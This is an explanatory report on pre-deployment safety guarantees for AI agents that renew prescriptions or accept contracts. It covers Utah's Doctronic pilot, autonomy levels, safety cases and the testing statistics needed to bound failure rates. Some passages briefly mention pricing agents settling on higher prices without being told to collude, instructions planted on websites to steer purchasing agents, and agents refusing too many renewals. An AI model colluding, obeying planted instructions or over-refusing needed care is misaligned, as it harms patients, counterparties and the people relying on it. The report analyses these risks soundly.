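# Should AI agents that treat patients or sign contracts need safety guarantees before deployment?

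## What are autonomous medical and contracting agents, and why are they put in the highest risk class?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines to reach a goal, rather than only giving answers. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which developers connect to email, databases, payment systems and other software. Some of these agents can now renew a patient's prescription or commit a company to a purchase without a person approving each action. A safety guarantee here means a claim about an agent's future behaviour that rests on evidence and that someone with the power to refuse has accepted. Whether these agents should need one before deployment depends a good deal on what they do and what happens when they get it wrong.

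Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI agent from the health company Doctronic handle requests to renew prescriptions for drugs such as lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company must first tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and where she can complain. Once she acknowledges this, the agent accepts the request, denies it or escalates it to a doctor. An accepted renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed clinician prescribed earlier, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an account of the programme by the law firm Hooper Lundy. A pharmacy then fills the prescription, and a doctor or pharmacist can still cancel the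 renewal until the patient takes the first tablet.

Renewing the prescription is right for most patients, since going without blood-pressure medicine is also dangerous. But lisinopril can injure a fetus, and it can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone whose kidneys are failing, so a prescription that suited a patient last year may harm her this year. The agent cannot take her blood pressure, although Drug Topics (2026) reported that the pharmacist can. A renewal can therefore be a life-critical intervention, meaning a medical act in which an error can kill or permanently injure the patient.

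Suppose a manufacturer needs cardboard boxes. An employee gives its purchasing agent a quantity, a delivery date and a top price. The agent searches suppliers' websites, compares quotes, opens the cheapest supplier's standard terms and clicks to accept them. The terms renew the order every year for five years unless the buyer cancels ninety days ahead, but the agent did not take this into account. The supplier buys board, reserves machine time and expects payment. If the law treats the click as the manufacturer's own act, the manufacturer owes the money whether or not any employee has read the terms. It can ask the supplier to release it, perhaps for a fee, but it cannot undo the order on its own.

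A person sets the goal for a medical or contracting agent, and the software works out the steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a goal, splits it into tasks, acts through tools, looks at the results and adjusts its plan, while humans check on it much less often than it acts.

An AI agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. In the first case the principal is the patient, though she had no say in how the agent works, and in the second it is the manufacturer. The developer builds the AI system and the deployer puts it to use. Doctronic does both, whereas a manufacturer would more likely rent its purchasing agent from a software vendor. EU law calls the developer the "provider", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployer can become a provider, for instance by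 putting its own name on a high-risk system. Lawyers also use "agent" in an older sense, to mean a person with authority to bind someone else, who is called a "legal agent" here.

### Five levels of autonomy

An autonomy level describes how much an AI agent may do without a person directing or approving it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user and treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step. The table applies this scale to medical and contracting agents.

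| Level | User's role | Renewing a prescription | Accepting a supplier's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: does the planning and calls on the agent for help | Doctor writes the renewal; agent fetches the last blood test on request | Buyer negotiates; agent explains a clause when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time | Agent checks for drug interactions while the doctor reads the history | Agent collects quotes; buyer edits the order |
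| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Agent prepares the renewal and asks the doctor about the dose | Agent runs the negotiation and asks whether price or delivery matters more |
| 4 | Approver: steps in only at obstacles or for acts that need a signature | Agent decides; doctor confirms before the prescription goes out | Agent picks the supplier and terms; buyer approves |
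| 5 | Observer: can read the log and press an off-switch | Agent sends the renewal | Agent accepts the terms |

The purchasing agent in the example works at level 5. Many companies would set a spending threshold, so the agent would work at level 4 above it and level 5 below it. The Utah agent is harder to place. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, a local news report, says that physicians review all renewals in the pilot. The agent works at level 4 if they do this before the prescription goes out, but at level 5 for that patient if they do it afterwards, because she may already have taken the drug.

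The scale also does not fit medicine neatly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which here is the patient, but she cannot judge a dose. Her safety depends instead on the involvement of a doctor she may never meet.

Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They write that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as closed test environments or material so complex that a human would only add errors. Prescription renewal and contracting at levels 4 and 5 go against that advice, unless each renewal or order counts as a small decision. Defenders of these uses tend to see them that way, which is reasonable for a routine refill or a box of printer paper.

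An agent's level in practice may also differ from its level on paper, because an approver who has clicked "yes" hundreds of times stops reading. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a way for banks to check this. They use their own five tiers, T0 to T4, and a deployment qualifies for the tier where a human approves every material action only if the approval log supports it. The log should show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. An institution can also insert harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the deployment moves to the next tier up in autonomy, regardless of its settings.

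### How risk tiers combine autonomy with consequence

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. Hsu and colleagues observe that, judged only by the actions it can take, a fully autonomous agent that reads files is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Most recent schemes therefore consider both autonomy and the actions available to the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as likelihood and impact. More autonomy makes an error more likely because the agent's behaviour is less predictable. Impact depends on things like the field's tolerance for error, the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The framework lists entering into a contract as an act that may be hard to reverse, because it triggers later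 obligations.

A case study in the same document shows how tiers work in practice. Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of tickets by itself, including password resets and similar requests. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

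Syed and colleagues assign risk tiers to whole fields rather than single tasks. Their top tier, "Critical", is for irreversible harm and includes healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems. Managing financial accounts falls one tier lower, where harm is significant but recoverable. They do not say where an ordinary purchase contract belongs. An agent that settles a lawsuit or signs away a patent seems to fit the top tier, but an order for boxes looks more like the second.

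The same doubt appears in Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. A single 3, or autonomy at level 5 of Feng's scale, puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. Even a medical system that only advises reaches the top tier if it handles regulated data such as patient records. Yet the paper's sample agent for purchasing and payments averages 1.25 and falls in the middle tier, because it receives a 1 for reversibility and a 1 for authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. The rubric assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions, so an agent that accepts terms on its own should score as high-risk. The sample score looks like a mistake, or at least like a description of a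 much more limited product.

Nannini and colleagues explain that high-risk status under the EU's AI Act depends on a system's field of use, not on how it works inside. An agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data is high-risk if its intended purpose makes it a medical device. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Ordinary contracting is not on that list, and a purchasing agent may have few duties under the Act beyond telling people that they are dealing with AI.

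So medical treatment ranks at or near the top of all these schemes, while contracting reaches the top only where the commitment is large or hard to undo. The rankings depend mostly on whether the action can be reversed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that monitoring catches errors and rollback repairs them only after the agent has acted. If the harm is permanent and larger than the institution can accept, neither is enough, and a safeguard has to stop the action beforehand.

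### The objection to fixed tiers

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed tiers and fixed autonomy levels suit adaptive systems poorly. The same model may summarise an article and then support a clinical decision. Its behaviour can shift as its data change, without triggering a new review. The way people use it can also change. When clinicians hardly ever override an advisory tool, it effectively makes the decisions, but the hospital still has only the safeguards it chose for a tool that advises.

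They would track three quantities rather than assign a one-time label: who has the authority to decide, how far the process runs without supervision, and how responsibility is divided. Categories then become thresholds on these scales, much as doctors define obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more. One threshold is the point at which people can no longer check every output and start checking samples.

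This is a strong argument against classifying an agent only once. It is a weaker argument against tiers themselves, which Engin and Hand would keep as regulatory anchors. They also admit that nobody has a standard way to measure an agent's position on their scales, and warn that categories which change too often cause their own confusion. Newer schemes partly address the problem of one-time classification. Liu and colleagues call their result a static snapshot and ask for a new assessment after significant changes. Hsu and colleagues assign the tier to one deployment, with its model version, tools and credentials, and a material change can void it. Slow drift that nobody records is still a problem. For the Utah agent, a useful warning sign would be doctors overruling it less often while also spending less time on each case.

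### How medical and contractual harm differ

A medical agent can injure a patient, while a contracting agent mostly loses money, which can be repaid. If the box supplier repays the manufacturer with interest, the manufacturer is roughly where it started, apart from the lost time, but compensating a patient for a ruined kidney doesn't repair the kidney.

A contract may bind at the click, but the parties can still cancel, renegotiate or go to court for months afterwards. A bad prescription renewal does no harm at first, which gives a pharmacist time to catch it, but the eventual harm may be irreversible. A purchasing agent may have nobody checking its orders, and it can place hundreds before anyone arrives at the office. IMDA's framework warns that this speed makes it hard for oversight to stop an unauthorised act before it does harm.

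Both kinds of agent exist in many copies. If a widely used model is wrong about a drug, the mistake could reach every patient who asks, not just one doctor's patients. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar risk in finance, where one compromised component or overly broad set of permissions on a shared platform would affect every agent at once, and assessing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. In contracting, the counterparty may use an agent too. IMDA raises the possibility that pricing agents at different firms watch each other and settle on higher prices without being told to collude.

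When a medical agent makes a mistake, the harm falls on the patient, who did not design the agent and usually cannot check its work. When a contracting agent makes a mistake, the principal bears the loss if the deal stands, and the counterparty bears it if a court lets the principal out of the deal. A company that deploys a purchasing agent at least chose the risk and can cap it or insure against it. The counterparty had less choice and may not have known it was dealing with software.

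### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person or professional would have taken. The think tank policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Interface, 2025) gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, and a customer falls in. The owner is liable because anyone could have foreseen the danger and closed the hatch. Normally the injured person must prove both the carelessness and that it caused the injury. Both are difficult to prove with an AI agent, because even its developer may be unable to explain why it acted as it did.

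Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. If a portable charger catches fire in normal use, the owner does not have to show what went wrong in the factory.

Attribution is the legal step that treats what a machine did as the act of a particular person or company. The law has long done something similar for human staff. When an electrician's faulty wiring burns down a house, the electrician's employer is liable. Software is neither an employee nor a legal person, so the law needs another way to attribute its actions. Attribution matters most for contracts, where the dispute is usually about whether the person or company using the software agreed to anything. Injured patients will rely more on negligence and product liability.

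All of these apply after something has happened, whereas rules such as licences and mandatory tests decide beforehand whether an agent may act. A legal system can use both. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before a self-driving car may use the road, and it also moves responsibility for how the car drives from the person inside to the company behind the technology. Interface noted in 2025 that AI agents had no comparable authorisation regime, which means more depends on how carefully users choose agents and developers document them. Utah's agreement with Doctronic combines both approaches on a small scale. The company must follow an agreed safety protocol from the start, and patients harmed by the agent keep all their usual legal remedies.

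## What could a safety guarantee promise before an agent is deployed?

Suppose the manufacturer that needs boxes asks a software vendor to guarantee that the vendor's purchasing agent is safe. The vendor could offer a proof that the agent follows a written set of rules, a ceiling on how often it makes mistakes, a written argument that it is safe enough for this job, a cap on what it can spend, or a promise to cover any losses. A hospital buying a prescribing agent could get the same five kinds of offer. People call all of them guarantees, but they cover different things and fail in different ways.

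| Promise | What the company claims | What it assumes | Who checks | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The agent meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do | The specification covers everything that matters | A proof-checking program, plus people who judge the specification | A change to any rule, tool or component in the proof |
| Bound on the failure rate | The agent fails at most, say, once in 1,000 cases | Test cases resemble real ones, and testers recognise failures | Testers, preferably independent ones | A new model version or a new kind of user |
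| Safety case | The agent is safe enough for one stated use | Every step of the argument holds | A regulator or other reviewer who can refuse | Evidence against an essential step, or use outside the stated conditions |
| Fixed limit | The agent cannot take certain actions, whatever the model produces | Every route to the action passes through the limit | Engineers who inspect the software and try to get round it | A second route, or a user who can change the limit |
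| Promise to pay | The company or its insurer will compensate for harm | The payer has the money, and the injured person can prove her claim | An insurer beforehand, a court afterwards | An exclusion, a low cap or a bankruptcy |

### What each promise leaves out

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. *Soteria* (2026) uses it to check an agent's plan against written policies before the agent starts, then monitors the agent and blocks any action that would break a policy. Across 207 tasks and four language models, the agents never violated the policies, and they succeeded 1.7 times as often as agents under the best competing methods. But a language model drafts those policies, and people add the ones it misses. If nobody writes a rule about contracts that renew automatically, an agent can satisfy every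 policy and still commit the manufacturer to buying boxes for five years.

Testers can put a bound on an agent's failure rate without a complete set of rules. They run the agent on many cases, count the failures and calculate the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a chosen level of confidence. This upper bound can be much higher than the failure rate they observed. For example, NHS hospitals use an automated telephone assistant called Dora to check on patients, including after cataract surgery. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) reports an early study in which Dora identified 94% of the patients about whom an eye doctor was concerned, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 98%. Dora missed 6% of these patients in the study, but its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

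*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance in safety-critical work, because nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail. This is too strong as an objection to failure rates, since testing on a random sample of real cases also turns up failures that nobody thought of. The objection holds when later use differs from the sample, for instance because someone starts planting instructions for purchasing agents on suppliers' websites.

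A fixed limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the AI model. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes agents for patients before, during and after surgery. Software stops the agents from assigning a bed or writing to a patient's record without a clinician's digital signature, however badly the model reasons. But a limit doesn't prevent mistakes that stay within it, and it has to restrict the right quantity. A cap of $15,000 per order would allow a $12,000 order that renews every year for five years, for a total of $60,000.

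A company can promise to compensate people its agent harms, but that is a commitment about what the company will do, not how the agent will behave. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering its AI. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reported that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Without these changes, an injured patient might have had to challenge the terms before she could benefit from the insurance.

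The manufacturer might reasonably settle for a well-designed spending cap and a promise to pay, since they limit its loss to a known sum. Compensation cannot replace a patient's kidney, so a medical agent needs some argument that the harm will not happen.

### A safety case for prescription renewals

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use. The evidence can include a proof, a failure-rate bound or a fixed limit. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes their spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

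*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, which is either true or false; evidence, such as test results; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to skimp on the argument. For example, a thousand correct renewals of allergy tablets are poor support for a claim about blood thinners. A useful case also includes the best reasons to doubt the argument, called rebuttals, and the conditions under which the claim holds.

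Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires a safety protocol rather than a safety case, but it supplies most of the material for one. A short case for a renewal agent could look like this:

- Claim: When the agent renews one of 192 listed drugs without a doctor's prior approval, patients come to serious harm no more often than when a doctor's office renews it.
- Conditions of use: The patient already has a prescription. The agent cannot start a drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, she must see a clinician. A new model version suspends the case until someone reviews it.
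- Argument: The agent identifies the right patient and drug, recognises when the drug has become unsafe for her, and passes such cases to a doctor. Pharmacists and later reviews catch enough of what it misses.
- Evidence: An identity check, a photo of the label and a pharmacy dispensing record confirm the prescription. The agent asks about eight matters, including side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. Doctors check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Then they review 5–10% of renewals each month.
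- Rebuttals: Each refill may need a clinician's judgement, and agreement between the agent and its reviewers may not mean that either is right.

Utah's doctors have raised both rebuttals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires reassessment, and asked the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered that the agent's questions mirror a clinician's assessment and that doctors were still approving every renewal. The second point will no longer apply once the agent acts without that approval. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

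The weakest step is the assumption that the agent recognises when a drug has become unsafe. The dispensing record shows which drugs the patient has collected, but not her laboratory results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. Kidney disease often causes no symptoms at first, so the woman on lisinopril whose kidneys are failing answers every question truthfully and the agent renews the drug. If the reviewing doctor sees only her answers and the same pharmacy record, he will probably approve it too. Her case then counts in the trial as an agreement, which is evidence in favour of the agent. Reviewing more cases would not fix this, because both the doctor and the agent lack the test result.

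The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that ordinary renewals are often based on just as little information. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue, and Utah's pharmacists can give emergency refills from their own records. This is a fair point about how medicine works, but the Office concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may know her. It also concedes that past test results matter most in long-term illness, the only kind the pilot covers.

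The Office also argues that the drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this seems inconsistent with the list. The list includes lisinopril and metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum uses as an example of why kidney tests matter.

The Office decided against the obvious fix, requiring the patient's medical record, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could shut many of them out. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record why any patient declines. It proposed firmer rules for a few drugs. Chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90. A similar rule for lisinopril would fix the safety argument for the woman with failing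 kidneys, because nobody would have to rely on how she feels.

An agent that could detect its own likely errors would also help. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians who prescribe, and most would not permit autonomous prescribing without "calibrated escalation", which means that the agent hands over the cases it is likely to get wrong and that its stated uncertainty matches its real error rate. Such an agent should report more uncertainty when a kidney test is missing.

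The protocol also sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase, though it lists what Doctronic will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the early results came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. An independent evaluation has started, according to State of Utah slides.

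### Keeping the case true after deployment

Feakins and colleagues criticise most existing safety cases for advanced AI because they mainly argue that nobody found a problem when testing the finished model. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and for which testing is only part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case serves only to approve a decision that someone has already made.

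Many deployers would struggle to meet this criticism. A hospital that rents a language model cannot document how the developer trained it. Lee and colleagues add that the model's owner may update it without notice, so the safety case may describe a system that no longer exists. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that a safety case for an agent track the authority people have delegated to the agent, the assumptions that have changed and the events that would invalidate the argument. It also warns that AI tools may select, summarise or produce some of the evidence.

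Safety also depends on how people work with the agent, which can change. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* reports that earlier templates for medical safety cases concentrated on the AI function and did not fully cover how clinicians work with it. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because harm depends on what happens to an output after it leaves the model. The safety argument in the renewal case depends on pharmacists stopping bad renewals, so someone should measure how often they do.

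A safety case that covers only single decisions can also miss harm that builds up over several. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) imagines a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the drug, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible on its own, but closing the task may delete the only reminder about the test.

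Liu and Liu propose that the agent's authority shrink or lapse automatically when the chance to correct a problem is running out, until a clinician renews it. They acknowledge that the thresholds still need clinical testing. Utah's limit on renewals without a visit is a crude version of the same idea, since it depends on the number of refills rather than the patient's condition.

### What counts as safe enough

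The claim in the sketch compares the agent with a doctor's office. This standard, "no worse than a reasonable clinician", is attractive because nobody has to say how many injuries are acceptable. Utah's slides include a similar comparison, reporting that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. The choice of clinician also matters, because an agent could match a doctor rushing through refills and still fall short of a reasonable one.

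An absolute failure rate avoids that problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of American nuclear plants, which it says must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. For medical agents, someone would have to choose the number and define failure. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune. Its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy shows that this figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not from renewals. If the same rate applied to 100,000 renewals, there would be 800 disagreements. Some of those would be the doctor's mistake, and many would be harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many patients would be hurt.

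British safety law often requires companies instead to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the burden of further ones would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. A regulator can also forbid a specific kind of failure altogether, such as renewing a drug that injures fetuses when the patient's record shows she is pregnant.

The same agent can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors' offices seriously harm 40 patients in every 100,000 renewals and the agent harms 20. The agent is safer than the doctors, but it still fails if the regulator allows at most 10. If a cheap blood test would have prevented 12 of the 20 injuries, the company has not done everything practicable. Adding the test reduces the total to 8, which satisfies the absolute limit, but the agent still violates the ban if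 one of those 8 patients was a woman whose record showed she was pregnant.

An agent can also do harm by refusing too many requests. If it refused almost all of them, it would rarely renew a dangerous drug, so it could satisfy both the absolute limit and the ban, but some patients would stop taking medicine they need. The Utah Office cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. A fair comparison with doctors has to include the harm from refusals.

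For contracts, banning a named failure is often more practical, because software can recognise an order above $50,000 more easily than a failing kidney.

### Asking for more evidence as risk rises

Syed and colleagues propose a Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle with six phases, from specification to monitoring. An agent must pass a set of checks before it moves to the next phase, and the requirements vary with its risk tier. In the lowest tier, a light self-assessment may be enough. Agents in the "High" tier need extensive structured testing and documented oversight. Agents in the "Critical" tier, which covers clinical AI, need formal safety analysis, independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), a regulator's prior approval "where applicable", and a person who can intervene before harm becomes irreversible.

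The last demand is the hardest for a renewal agent to meet. Syed and colleagues base the time allowed for intervention partly on the fastest plausible route to harm. Here, that may be the few hours between the agent's decision and the patient's first tablet. Monthly sampling is far too slow to prevent such harm, so Utah's third phase would qualify only if the pharmacist counts as the person who can intervene and has enough information to do so.

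The framework is weaker on who can block deployment. The "responsible party" must accept the remaining risks before the agent is deployed, but that party could be the company itself. Where no regulator has to approve the agent, a company might collect a lot of evidence without showing it to anyone who can stop the deployment. Syed and colleagues also state that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

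The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, would put a national authority in that position for any system with at least one of three strengths: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one strength would need a safety audit. For a system with two, the company would have to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. For a system with all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety and security plan before training. Before deployment, authorities wherever the system can be used would also have to certify a formal verification that it meets its specifications, which include cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill-switch that nobody can remove.

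A further tier would ban systems outright instead of requiring a guarantee. It covers systems that use more than 10²⁷ computing operations in training or more than 10²⁰ per second in operation. The ban would last until countries agree to lift the cap.

An agent that renews prescriptions without significant oversight is strong in autonomy, and a modern language model gives it expert-level intelligence. An authority could also consider it general if it assesses the model, which can discuss almost anything, but not if it assesses the product, which only renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. If the agent is considered narrow, the company would need a numerical bound on major harm. If it is considered general, the company would need a mathematical proof. But the specifications that the Future of Life Institute lists are mostly about keeping the system under control, so an authority would have to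 add medical ones, such as a specification concerning the patient's kidneys. The agent that buys boxes could fall into the same tier, because the Institute classifies systems by their capabilities rather than by how much harm their mistakes would do.

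## How much testing would show that an agent is safe enough?

Suppose a regulator will let the renewal agent act alone only if it seriously harms no more than one patient in 10,000. The company runs the agent on test cases and finds no serious errors. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up. Testers therefore report both the failure rate they observed and an upper limit on the true rate, called a confidence bound.

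### The arithmetic of a clean record

Assume that the agent has the same chance p of failing on every case, and that the cases are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of passing one case is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 250 cases in a row about 8% of the time. By the usual standard, testers rule out a failure rate only if a clean record would then have a chance below 5%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

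(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 clean cases, this gives 1.2%. When n is large, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses it and calls for a few hundred runs per condition to show that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time.

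Even if the agent were right about all of the first 250 patients in Utah's trial, its failure rate could still be 1,200 per 100,000 renewals, 120 times the limit in the example.

If the agent fails once, the bound has to allow for records with either no failures or one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

If an agent fails once in n cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.7/n. With 250 cases, one failure therefore raises the bound from 1.2% to 1.9%. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for a simulated robot. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, testers need 45 runs if they see no failures, 77 if they see one and 132 if they see three.

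The table uses 95% confidence and assumes that a doctor needs five minutes to judge each case.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Doctor's time for the clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 250,000 hours |

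A manufacturer that accepts one bad order in 100 could finish its testing in a week. Testing to the regulator's limit for renewals would take one doctor more than a year, and testing to a limit of one bad order in a million would take about 125 years.

Requiring 30,000 cases without a failure can also reject agents that meet the regulator's limit. An agent that harms 8 patients in 100,000 is within the limit but has only a 9% chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

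A company may also report a failure rate of 0% without giving the number of cases. Zero failures in 30 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined such claims by AI developers and found that OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Testing an agent 300 times on one patient's request shows much less about its safety than testing it on requests from 300 patients.

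### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If a system just met that requirement, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

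Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. A system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. A renewal agent fits this exception better than an aircraft does, since a computer can run test cases much faster than patients send requests. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is right, so the last column of the table matters.

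Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a clean record should last. For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. So an agent that has handled 30,000 renewals without failing has an even chance of handling the next 30,000 without failing. They concluded that even if engineers built an extremely reliable system, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. Britain's nuclear industry already took this limit into account. Under its guidelines, nobody could claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well.

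In the best-known version of the argument, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) estimated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The lowest figure comes from the same formula. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles without a death. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to cover those distances, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide the evidence.

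Ordinary tests are still useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean record on a public benchmark of 520 prompts is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%. But the same benchmark is nearly useless for rare harms, because a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts is almost as likely to produce a clean record as one that does harm half as often.

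### Ways to need fewer tests

Testers can save a lot of work by concentrating on known dangers. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 who asks for lisinopril has failing kidneys. A random sample of 30,000 requests would include only about 30 such patients. If testers instead write 3,000 varied cases of patients with failing kidneys and the agent stops the drug every time, it misses at most one such patient in 1,000. This failure then affects at most one lisinopril request in a million, which would take three million random requests to show. The method only works for dangers that someone has thought of, and the test cases must give the agent no more information than it would have in use.

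An assessor can also count evidence from before the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues replied to Kalra and Paddock that people always know something about a car before they put it on the road. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a limited belief about the system and the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit that belief.

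For the renewal agent, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that it is good, meaning that it fails at most once in a million cases. The method assumes that a bad agent fails just over once in 10,000 cases, which is just above the limit and so hardest to detect. Her odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so a clean record must be about 2.1 times as likely from a good agent as from a bad one. A bad agent would get through 7,500 cases without failing about 47% of the time, and a good one almost always would. So 7,500 clean cases are enough, compared with about 30,000 if she ignored her prior belief. If she starts out only 10% sure, she needs about 52,000. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, where the required test distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million with a strong prior belief and rose to 476 million with a weak one.

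The method still assumes a constant failure rate, independent cases and an unchanging system. It also needs a good reason for the 90%. In a car, that could be a simple emergency braking system that engineers can verify separately. Developers have less evidence to justify the figure for a language model. A developer might point to its earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other information should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. To justify 90%, the developer would need eight similar agents that all met the goal, and it would face the same difficulty in showing that each of them fails at most once in a million cases.

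### What breaks the arithmetic for AI agents

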